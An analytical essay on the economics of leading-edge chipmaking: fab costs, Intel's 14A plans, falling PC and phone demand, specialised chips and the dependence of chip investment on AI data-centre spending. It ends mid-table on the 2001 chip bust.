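At the moment they are growing very fast. According to the Financial Times article, Intel once argued that a company needed about $9 billion in annual revenue to build new fabs, which was 1.8 times Gwern's figure for the cost of a fab in 2010. At the same ratio, a company today would need $54 billion, and TSMC's annual revenue is more than three times that. Leading-edge customers are clearly spending enough to support more than one manufacturer, but a challenger's difficulty is winning their orders.

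### Intel's warning about 14A

In July 2025 Intel said it might slow or stop the development of 14A, its next process after 18A, if it didn't find a major outside customer. TechSpot's *Intel's 14A chip process in jeopardy* (2025) reports that Intel expected to use High-NA lithography machines for several layers, and said it needed outside orders as well as its own products to justify the cost. If Intel dropped 14A, a foundry such as TSMC could make its most advanced future chips. Intel also cancelled large plants planned for Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio.

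A year later, Intel had run out of capacity after cancelling fabs in three countries, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In July 2026 it brought production on its 14A process forward by a year. *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that trial production of Intel's own chips is due to begin in the second half of 2027, with high volumes in 2028.

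In November 2026 Intel announced its first outside customer for the 18A family but didn't name it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough capacity at TSMC for their own processors, as Bajarin explained in Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. In December, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that some potential customers were interested in paying in advance or buying a stake in Intel to secure capacity, but he gave no names or amounts. *Intel-Aktie* (2026) reports that Intel has also removed a warning about 14A from its regulatory filings.

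It is less certain that 14A has the major customer Intel asked for. *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026), a user-submitted article on 凤凰网, says Tesla has confirmed it will use 14A in its TeraFab project, but TeraFab has also been negotiating with TSMC.

Intel's reversal fits the revenue test better than Rupp and Selberherr's cap. Intel doubted that its own sales could support another leading-edge process, but it never said that the world economy couldn't. Then customers ran short of chips, and a process that had looked too expensive became worth developing again. That could change before 2028. In late October 2026 Intel warned that its quarterly revenue would be at least $1 billion below analysts' estimates, partly because of a slump in PC sales. It also said it couldn't make enough processors for data centres.

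### Why nobody can build a fiftieth of a fab

A company that can't afford a $30 billion fab can't just build one a fiftieth of the size for $600 million, because many of the machines have a minimum size. An EUV lithography machine, for example, fires a laser at droplets of molten tin to turn them into plasma, which gives off the light used for printing. A cheaper machine with a much weaker laser would fail to make the plasma, so it would print nothing rather than print more slowly.

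According to 3DTested's figures, a 5-nanometre fab that makes only 1,000 wafers a month would need less than a third of one EUV machine's capacity. It would still have to buy a whole machine, so its EUV equipment would cost over three times as much per wafer as in a large fab. Many other machines would also be idle most of the time, and the small fab would need the same process development as a large one.

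Dividing fab costs by gross world product doesn't account for the fact that a fab can't be bought in fractions. An economy that can spend only a fiftieth of the price of a fab gets no chips from that process, rather than a fiftieth as many, and has to use an older process.

But companies can share the cost of a fab. Rupp and Selberherr noted that joint funding could push their economic limit many years into the future, perhaps so far that chips would reach physical limits first. Intel and Micron, for example, jointly built a flash memory fab that cost over $3 billion. A foundry also spreads the cost of a fab, in this case among its customers. A designer that needs 5,000 wafers a month, a tenth of a fab's output, can buy them at $25,000 each for $1.5 billion a year instead of building a whole fab.

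Sharing fabs would stop helping when all the customers together could no longer fill one or pay for it. The industry is a long way from that point. If TSMC keeps its capital expenditure at about $60 billion a year, it will spend $180 billion in three years, enough for six fabs at today's price. It needs some of that money for packaging and older processes, but the cost of a fab could still rise severalfold before TSMC could no longer afford even one.

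### What a single maker would do

If only one maker were left at the leading edge, buyers would pay more. When a monopolist faces a constant price elasticity of demand η above 1, its profit is highest when its margin over the cost of making one more unit is 1/η of the price. That is 50 per cent for an η of 2 and 77 per cent for an η of 1.3. TSMC still has competitors, but its gross margin of 66.4 per cent is already close to what a monopolist would choose with an η of 1.5. The comparison is rough, because gross margin also deducts the cost of equipment that TSMC has already bought, and TSMC can't quickly make more wafers.

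A high margin makes computing more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily make price-performance improve more slowly. When a foundry's margin goes from 50 to 66 per cent, its prices rise by 47 per cent. At the rate of progress Epoch AI found, that would set buyers of AI chips back about a year, and in practice less, because wafers are only part of the price of a chip. Once the margin stopped rising, price-performance could improve as fast as before. The extra profit could also help pay for the next process.

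The bigger worry is that a sole maker might introduce new processes more slowly. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year from its current process, and a new process would raise this to $48 billion for five years. If the new process costs $60 billion to develop and equip, the maker would gain only an extra $40 billion from it, so it has reason to wait. A challenger has no existing profits to protect. If it could capture most of the $48 billion a year, it would gain up to $240 billion over five years and would build straight away.

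A single maker would still have some reasons to keep improving its chips. Chips last for years, so customers who already own enough will buy more only if the new ones are clearly better. Large customers can also help a challenger, as Nvidia did when it invested in Intel. These pressures are weakest during a shortage, when customers will take whatever they can get. Bajarin describes the leading edge as a premium tier whose buyers use chips so profitably that they don't haggle over the cost of a transistor.

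The hard disk industry, which shrank from scores of manufacturers to three, shows the risk of relying on so few. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of a region that made about a quarter of the world's disks, and prices jumped. The price per gigabyte paid by Backblaze, a data backup company that buys many disks, took two years to return to its level just before the floods.

Hard disk prices fell more slowly afterwards than they had before. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45 per cent in the two years to January 2011 and by only 26 per cent in the two years to January 2017. Gwern had predicted a return to the old rate of decline, and saw no sign of prices falling unusually fast as manufacturers caught up on delayed improvements. Gwern suggests that the mergers weakened the pressure to cut prices. But buyers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets, and hard disks may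 have been getting harder to improve, so the mergers may explain only part of the slowdown.

### Whether governments could slow the industry

Gwern's main argument is that expensive, concentrated fabs would let governments slow Moore's law on purpose. Gwern wrote the essay around 2012 to ask whether regulation could delay the emulation of human brains, the technology whose arrival Sandberg and Bostrom were trying to predict. Gwern argues only that governments probably could do this, not that they should.

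A leading-edge fab would be hard to hide because it needs an enormous building, a large supply of ultra-pure water and, in one case that Gwern cites, 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity. If regulation drove companies to build many small fabs instead, they would lose the savings of large-scale production. Chips would get more expensive and progress would slow, as the regulators would want.

An accident at a single fab can affect world supply. In 2010 a power failure of 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba fab threatened to cut world shipments of flash memory by about 7.5 per cent over the following two months. But an analyst expected no effect over the full year, so a short disruption need not change the long-run trend. To slow the trend, governments would have to keep restricting fabs or research for years.

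Gwern compares this with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which few countries have acquired. But most governments want fewer countries to have nuclear weapons, whereas nearly everyone benefits from cheaper chips, and governments are currently subsidising fabs. The United States used the industry's concentration much as Gwern had described when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in 2022, but it did so to hold back one country rather than the whole industry.

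A worldwide slowdown would need China's agreement. Gwern thought China was very unlikely to agree, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements. In 2012 all leading-edge fabs were in the United States or in places friendly to it. Gwern cited a Chinese processor designer's projection that China's chips would match Intel's by about 2031. If China could also make such chips itself, the United States and its allies could no longer slow progress at the leading edge on their own.

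## Full markets, good-enough machines and specialised chips

Customers could slow the chip industry unintentionally by spending less, whereas governments would have to restrict chips on purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom put lowered demand first on their list of market changes. Demand can fall gradually over many years as well as in a crash.

One possible cause is saturation, when nearly everyone who wants a product already owns it. Another is that machines become good enough that their owners no longer value extra speed. Some buyers may also switch to specialised chips, which do a few kinds of calculation very well, and stop paying for improvements to the general-purpose processors that everyone else uses.

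A year's sales consist of first-time purchases and replacements:

sales = growth in units in use + (units in use ÷ replacement interval)

Suppose 100 million people could use a product, and each owner replaces it every four years. In a year when the number of owners rises from 60 million to 80 million, manufacturers sell 20 million units to new owners and 15 million as replacements, for a total of 35 million. Once all 100 million people own one, sales drop to 25 million a year, although more people use the product than ever. If owners then start keeping each unit for five and a half years, sales drop again, to about 18 million a year.

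| Cause | Sales | Replacement intervals | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Level off at the number of replacements | Stay the same | Price cuts attract few new buyers |
| Good-enough machines | Fall below the old number of replacements | Lengthen | Buyers pay less extra for faster models |
| Specialised chips | Fall for general processors and rise for specialised ones | Lengthen for those who stay, if progress slows | General processors cost more or improve more slowly |

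Owners keep their computers longer when new machines are hardly faster, so longer replacement intervals don't prove that they have lost interest in speed. If price-performance improves by 48 per cent a year, someone who replaces a four-year-old computer gets 4.8 times the performance for the same money. At 8 per cent a year, they get only 36 per cent more, and many people who would pay for a much faster computer would keep the old one.

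### Personal computers and smartphones

Annual PC shipments peaked at about 353 million in 2011 and fell to 259 million in 2018, a drop of 26 per cent. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, as saying that owners used to replace their PCs every four years but by 2016 did so every five to six. If the number of PCs in use stayed the same, lengthening the replacement interval from 4 to 5.5 years would cut sales by 27 per cent. Longer intervals could therefore explain the entire fall, though the close match is partly coincidence. Tablets and phones also took over some tasks people once did on PCs.

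Buyers came back mostly for reasons other than speed. Shipments jumped to 340 million in 2021, when people needed computers to work and study at home during the pandemic, and fell to 242 million by 2023. In 2025 they rose by 9.1 per cent to over 270 million, according to Gartner (2026). *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) gives a total of 284.7 million from the market research firm IDC, which counts PCs differently. Microsoft had ended support for Windows 10, which pushed many owners to upgrade, and sellers were stocking up because they feared tariffs and memory shortages.

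Thompson and Spanuth doubt that people have all the speed they need. Users have said for decades that they do, and then gone on to use processors orders of magnitude faster. Few people can see how a faster processor will help them until someone has written software that uses it. For example, a speed-up might let a designer improve speech recognition, which another company might then build into a spreadsheet program. On this view, PC owners waited longer to replace their machines because processors were improving slowly and little new software needed the extra speed. The shipment figures fit this explanation as well as they fit the explanation that existing machines were good enough.

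Smartphones show saturation more clearly. Shipments peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016 and had fallen to 1.27 billion by 2025. The number of phones in use grew by only 2 per cent in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*. Counterpoint Research's *smartphone replacement cycle forecast 2016 2029* puts the average replacement interval at 43 months in 2024, so owners replace about 28 per cent of phones each year. At those rates, only about 7 per cent of sales add to the number of phones in use. The share would be over 40 per cent if the number in use were still growing by 20 per cent a year.

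Phone owners have also been waiting longer to upgrade. In the United States, the average wait rose from 23 months in 2014 to 31 months in 2018. SellCell's *How Often Do People Upgrade Their Phone?* gives a worldwide interval of 2.6 years in 2016 and 3.5 in 2025, though it is a blog post by a trade-in company and therefore weaker evidence. If people still replaced their phones every 2.6 years, manufacturers would sell about 1.7 billion a year. Sales stopped growing because the market was saturated, then fell because people kept their phones longer.

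Despite this, leading-edge chip manufacturing kept advancing. TSMC began volume production on its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 3-nanometre process in 2022. Phone processors were among the first products made on each, even though phone sales were below their peak.

The slump of 2026 has a different cause, because AI data centres were taking so much of the world's memory chips that prices rose steeply. In the third quarter PC shipments fell by 20.1 per cent from a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), and phone shipments fell by a record 22 per cent, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). If full markets or contented owners had caused the slump, prices would have fallen.

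A shortage could still change habits permanently. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that IDC expects PC shipments of 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. Counterpoint Research had predicted that the replacement interval for phones would shorten to 40.4 months by 2029. It now finds that people are keeping their phones longer than it had estimated and increasingly considering refurbished ones, according to The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026). Some of these people may find that a five-year-old phone suits them and keep their next one just as long.

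### An empty fab in Arizona

In 2011, Intel announced Fab 42, a factory in Chandler, Arizona, that was to cost more than $5 billion and make 14-nanometre chips. PC shipments fell by about 10 per cent in 2013, and in January 2014 Intel said it would leave the new building empty and install 14-nanometre equipment in older buildings on the same site.

Stopping at that point saved most of the money. If machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a fab, a $5 billion fab without them costs only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Intel could also finish the fab later. In 2017 it announced it would spend $7 billion to complete Fab 42 for 7-nanometre chips. The fab opened in 2020, but made 10-nanometre chips.

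Weak demand reduced Intel's capacity but didn't stop it from moving to the 14-nanometre process, which went into production elsewhere. The effect on later generations is harder to judge. In 2016 Intel moved from a new process every two years to one every three, and began writing off its equipment over five years instead of four. Thompson and Spanuth see this as a way to spread rising costs over more chips. Over the previous decade, Intel's spending on research and new facilities had grown from 60 per cent of the cost of making its products to more than 100 per cent. By their rough calculation, a company that spends $20 billion a year to introduce a process every three years would need $40 billion a year to do it every eighteen months.

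Intel's technical trouble with its 10-nanometre process would have slowed it down even in a booming market. TSMC kept advancing in the same years with phone makers as its customers, so the weak PC market hurt Intel, which depended on PCs, much more than it hurt leading-edge chipmaking as a whole.

### Why hard drives stopped getting cheaper so fast

Hard drives show a much larger slowdown. By the mid-2010s, the price Backblaze paid per gigabyte took twice as long to halve as it had just before the 2011 Thai floods. The floods can't explain a slowdown that lasted for years, since prices showed no sign of returning to their earlier trend.

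Mergers are a more plausible cause. Seagate took over Samsung's disk business in 2011, and Western Digital took over Hitachi's in 2012. But higher profit margins alone can't account for such a long slowdown. If costs had kept falling at the old rate of 26 per cent a year while prices fell by only 14 per cent, the ratio of price to cost would have doubled in five years, and a manufacturer that started with a gross margin of 20 per cent would have reached 62 per cent. Seagate's stayed around 30 per cent or lower through the mid-2010s. If the mergers mattered, it was probably because they gave the remaining companies less reason to hurry their research.

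The research was getting harder in any case. In the 2000s engineers increased the amount of data on a given area of disk by around 40 per cent a year, but in the 2010s the gain was well below 20 per cent a year. In 2012 Seagate demonstrated a way past the limits of the old method, using a laser to heat each spot on the disk as the drive writes to it. It didn't ship such drives in large volumes until 2024.

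Many people also had drives that were big enough. Someone with 200 gigabytes of files gains nothing from a four-terabyte disk, and may prefer a smaller but much faster flash drive. Annual shipments of hard drives fell from about 650 million in 2010 to about 260 million in 2020. However, data centre operators still wanted as much cheap storage as they could get, so a company able to cut the price per gigabyte faster would have found customers.

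Technical difficulty seems to explain most of the slowdown, because it is the only explanation that predicts both slow gains in density and ordinary profit margins. Weak consumer demand may have made the technical problems harder to solve. Laptop owners who switched to flash no longer helped pay for better disks, so the data centres that still bought disks had to cover more of the cost.

### When it pays to leave the general processor

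Thompson and Spanuth worry that something similar is happening to processors. They compare computers with electric motors. In the 1910s the American company Hamilton-Beach sold a general-purpose home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Today a fan and a blender each have a motor designed for the job, though a universal motor might have become standard. Thompson and Spanuth think computers stayed general-purpose for so long because general-purpose processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook any specialised rival.

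A specialised chip can be much faster because its designers don't have to provide for every kind of program. It works best when a task consists of many calculations that can run at the same time, follow a predictable order, need little data from memory and don't require great precision. An Nvidia GPU of 2016 ran at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor, but it could do 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for the Intel chip.

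In their model, a user can buy one specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of general processors, each better than the last. The specialised chip starts out faster and then stays the same. The user should specialise if it does more work in total over the period that the money covers. The break-even point is

P_s / P_u = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

where P_s is the performance of the specialised chip, P_u is that of today's general processor, λ is the yearly improvement in the price-performance of general processors and T is the number of years. The right-hand side is the average performance of the general processors over those years, with today's set at 1.

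T depends on how much more the specialised chip costs:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

Here m is how long a user keeps a general processor, F is the fixed cost of designing the specialised chip, κ is the cost of making one more chip of either kind and N is the number of specialised chips that share the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and κ at $50. They assume fixed costs add another $50 to each general processor, which therefore costs $100.

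Suppose 83,000 users share the design. Each pays $361 of the fixed cost plus $50 for manufacturing, or $411 in all. That would buy 4.1 general processors, enough for about 16.5 years. If general processors improve by 48 per cent a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, the last one will be over 600 times as good as the first, and the average will be about 100 times as good, so a specialised chip has to be 100 times as fast to compete. If general processors improve by only 8 per cent a year, as they did from 2008 to 2013, the average is just twice as good as the first, so a twofold speed-up is enough.

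| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the fixed cost. In 2018 a specialised chip made with a leading-edge process cost about $80 million to develop, which would multiply every figure in the table by 2.7. Users may also have to rewrite their software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate costs about $11 a line. That adds about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines, but around $500 million for one as large as Microsoft Office. Once users have paid to rewrite their programs, they are less likely to return to general processors.

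The model probably exaggerates the effect of the slowdown. It spreads the cost of a specialised chip over 16.5 years in the example, and over 82 years for the 15,000 chips in the top row, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. If the 83,000 users replaced their $411 chips after five years, and could instead spend the money on 3.3 general processors running side by side, they would need roughly a 10-fold speed-up to justify specialising when general processors improve by 48 per cent a year, and a 4-fold one at 8 per cent. The slowdown still makes specialising easier to justify, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than 50.

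The figure of 8 per cent is also in doubt. It comes from an official American price index. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that this index had become misleading because Intel no longer cut the prices of old chips when it introduced new ones. They estimated that quality-adjusted prices were still falling by around 40 per cent a year. But a standard test of processor speed also shows a marked slowdown, from gains of 52 per cent a year before 2005 to 22 per cent afterwards. If Thompson and Spanuth's formula uses 22 per cent, the 83,000 users would need nearly an 8-fold speed-up.

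### The fast lane and the slow lane

When users switch from general processors to specialised chips, the cost of improving general processors is spread over fewer sales. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 billion on a new generation and sells 200 million processors, so each must cover $50 of that fixed cost. If a quarter of the buyers leave, each remaining processor must cover about $67. The manufacturer can raise its price from $100 to $117, spend less on the next generation or wait longer before starting it. All three slow the improvement in price-performance, so the next group of users needs a smaller speed-up from specialised chips to make switching worthwhile.

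Thompson and Spanuth call this a fragmenting cycle. Users with suitable tasks and enough money move into a "fast lane" of specialised chips that keep improving quickly, while everyone else stays in a "slow lane" of general processors that improve less and less.

Some users are left with slowly improving general-purpose chips because specialised ones would hardly help them. If two people try to withdraw $100 each from an account that holds $125, a bank's database has to handle one request before the other, so it can't gain much from doing many things at once. Climate modellers could benefit from their own chips, but there are too few modellers to pay for the design. Thousands of small businesses might together buy enough chips to cover that cost, but they have no practical way to order jointly. Cloud companies can help these businesses by developing a chip and renting it out, as Google does.

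Even some users who switch to specialised chips are worse off. A company that specialises only because general processors are improving more slowly has to pay for new software and accept a less flexible machine. Users of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, are in a better position because, according to Thompson and Spanuth, they would probably have specialised anyway.

### Where the AI money went

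The split they predicted happened. Google was an early example. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, and it designed its own AI chip instead. Some AI chips are less specialised than the model assumes. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* calls GPUs "semi-specialized" because scientists and engineers can use them for many kinds of calculation.

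Thompson and Spanuth wrongly expected specialised chips to weaken demand for the leading edge, because such chips would often use older processes and be replaced less often. In the version they published in 2021, they calculated that if costs kept rising by 13 per cent a year and the market grew by no more than 5 per cent, the leading edge would support only one manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as proof that the trends couldn't continue, not as a forecast. Slow market growth was the trend that ended. TSMC's revenue has risen by about 25 per cent a year since 2020, in the later years mostly because of AI, and Intel and Samsung are still competing with it.

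Many of the people Thompson and Spanuth interviewed also doubted that it would be worth shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC has since introduced three more generations. The gaps between them have lengthened, as Thompson and Spanuth expected, but the longest gap, from 2022 to 2025, came when money for new fabs was plentiful. This suggests that the slowdown came more from technical difficulty than from a lack of customers.

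They were partly right about older processes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, although phones with 3-nanometre processors had been on sale since 2023. Phone makers have often paid for the first wafers of a new process, and AI companies have followed a generation later with much larger orders. This may be changing with TSMC's A16 process, which suits high-performance chips better than phones.

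AI chips could become a separate market without taking money out of the investment loop because most of the spending on them was new. The model describes users who stop buying general processors, but few companies had run large AI systems on them before. AI chips also need the same lithography machines and much of the same process research as general processors. When Nvidia's orders help TSMC pay for a better process, designers of general processors can use it too.

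Thompson and Spanuth are more convincing about who benefits. Now that transistors barely get cheaper, the improvement that all chips share is small, and design changes such as using numbers with fewer bits don't help a bank's database. Even scientists who had relied on GPUs see slow hardware improvement for work that needs 64-bit precision.

The slow lane has another problem, which the model leaves out. Thompson and Spanuth feared that users who left would stop paying for fabs, but AI companies now pay so much that other customers struggle to get capacity. Although the loop still produces better manufacturing processes, these customers have to outbid AI companies to use them.

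## Dependence on AI spending, and what a sudden fall would do

AI companies now outbid other customers for space in leading-edge fabs, so the investment loop has come to depend on them. High-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21 per cent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. In 2020, smartphones brought in nearly half. High-performance computing also includes ordinary processors for servers and PCs, so AI's share is lower than 68 per cent.

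TSMC earned about $15 billion in the quarter from everything else it makes. That comes to $60 billion a year, roughly what it plans to spend on fabs and equipment in 2026. Without AI, TSMC would need fewer fabs, but it couldn't pay to expand at anything like this pace.

### What the buyers spend and what AI earns

Four companies with huge data centres do most of the spending. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet rent out much of their computing power, while Meta mainly uses its own. The 2025 forecasts in the table come from Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο* (2025) and the 2026 ones from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

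| Company | Capital expenditure forecast for 2025 | Capital expenditure forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $125 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91–93 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $94 billion or more (year to June 2026) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $70–72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $380 billion | $720–740 billion |

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest cloud companies.

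AI companies earn far less than this. Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. The four big buyers spent over $210 billion in the same quarter, nearly eight times the two companies' combined revenue.

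Comparing those two figures exaggerates the problem, because a data centre earns money for years. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65 per cent of its investment in AI and other infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. If all four companies divide their 2026 spending of about $730 billion in the same way, their buildings last 20 years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the formula used earlier for a fab gives the amount they would need to earn after running costs as about $139 billion a year. That would rise to $180 billion if newer chips made the servers uneconomic after only four years, so fast progress in price-performance makes AI chips riskier to buy.

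Cloud revenue is growing on roughly this scale. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) puts the third-quarter revenue of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alphabet's cloud businesses at about $110 billion. The growth rates it gives imply an increase of $39 billion from a year earlier, or $157 billion over a full year. The companies have to pay for electricity and staff out of this revenue, and some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. But the growth makes the 2026 spending look less reckless than the eightfold gap suggests. A trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would require about another $190 billion a year in revenue.

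Some of the cloud revenue also comes from AI companies that are spending their investors' money. That revenue can't continue indefinitely unless those companies find enough paying customers.

### How the buyers finance the gap

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash and spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). They had also cut share buybacks by 83 per cent, to $13.6 billion, so they can't free much more cash that way.

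They are now borrowing and selling shares. LaC News24 reports that the same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion from new shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The ratings company S&P expects six of the largest spenders to pay out more cash than their businesses bring in during 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

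Most of the large AI spenders can afford to borrow. In July 2026, the ratings company Moody's put the direct debt of six of these companies at roughly $460 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Five of the six generated more cash than that in nine months. Oracle is in a weaker position, and S&P has cut its rating to one notch above junk. Direct debt excludes long-term commitments, such as Alphabet's to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy.

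Some suppliers are financing their customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon and $114.5 billion from Google, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's share sale, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A group of banks and investment firms has set up a $63 billion company that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

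Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the designer's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the designer reports $10 billion of sales and a gross profit of $7 billion, and it also owns part of the AI company. But no outside customer has paid anything yet, and the two companies together have spent $3 billion to have chips made. The designer's stake could be worth far more than $3 billion if the AI company succeeds, but if the AI company fails, the designer loses the $3 billion and a customer.

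TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that the company doesn't finance its customers, or their customers, in this way (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). But TSMC makes chips for companies that do, so its sales still depend partly on these arrangements.

### How demand could collapse

The argument that this demand could collapse starts from the small number of buyers. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists eight companies that plan to spend a total of about $970 billion, though over slightly different financial years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for three-quarters of it, so if two of them cut back in the same year, the others could hardly make up the difference. An analyst on the July call suggested that TSMC relied more than ever on its five largest customers. Wei wasn't worried, because many new companies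 were also entering the AI industry.

New companies offer only limited protection if they depend on the same users and investors as the old ones. The four largest buyers can also draw on profits from advertising, shopping and software. But The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and that Amazon's online stores grew by only 2 per cent.

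AI revenue also has to keep growing very fast. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). It can't cancel most of its computing contracts (Dina, *We must pay Google the difference*, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that OpenAI's computing will cost around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Over four years, the two companies' bills would average about $300 billion a year. Their combined revenue, at the latest rates, is about $118 billion a year, and it would have to average two and a half times that just to pay for computing.

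Anthropic could plausibly grow that much. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, but revenue would still more than quadruple in a year at that quarterly rate.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its projections. The company has told investors to expect sales of about $105 billion in 2027.

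Buyers who depend on borrowed money may have to stop spending when lenders lose confidence, even if their plans would eventually have been profitable. Confidence dropped in October 2026, when the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell roughly 10 per cent from its peak. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, but the four largest buyers barely changed their plans. Microsoft reduced its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, and only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Chip shares had also fallen in July on fears of lower spending, then recovered when the cloud companies published their plans, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Falling share prices can make it harder to raise money, but so far they have not reliably predicted chip orders.

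The orders themselves may overstate what customers need. Wei said he believed every customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TechSpot took this to mean that adding up the forecasts would exaggerate real demand. This can happen even if every customer is honest. Suppose the AI market needs a million chips next year, and three companies each expect to win half of it. Together they ask for 1.5 million chips, so at least one must be wrong. Market shares can swing widely. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic rose from about 20 per cent in January 2026 to nearly 60 per cent, then dropped to the mid-30s.

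TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and checks whether customers are really building data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Even so, it is expanding very quickly. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

Chip sales could fall steeply even while people use AI more and more. Suppose data centres have 100 units of computing power and replace a sixth of it each year. If they double their capacity in one year, they buy 100 extra units and 17 replacements, or 117 in all. If they expand by only 20 per cent the next year, they buy 40 extra units and 33 replacements, or 73 in all, a fall of 37 per cent. If price-performance also improves by 49 per cent that year, spending on chips falls by 58 per cent.

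A decision by AI laboratories to slow down could start such a fall. *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that worries about the dangers of AI led to calls in autumn 2026 for leading American laboratories to slow down deliberately. Zavier Wong, a market analyst quoted in the article, said chipmakers would soon feel the effects if laboratories developed new models more slowly or buyers faced higher funding costs. But laboratories also need chips to run the models they already sell, and Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories use less than half of all AI computing power. A slowdown in research would therefore remove only part of the demand at first. It would do more damage if businesses were investing in data centres mainly because they expected much better models.

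### The bust of 2001

The chip industry went through a similar collapse in 2001. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, and many buyers ordered more parts than they needed because they feared shortages. When the funding ran out, orders collapsed. Cisco, a large maker of internet equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

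The table combines sales figures from industry associations with figures from Intel's annual reports.

| Year | World chip sales | Sales of chipmaking equipment | Intel's revenue | Intel's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $204 billion | $48 billion | $33.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2001 | $139 billion | $28 billion | $26.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2002 | $141 billion | $20 billion | $26.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
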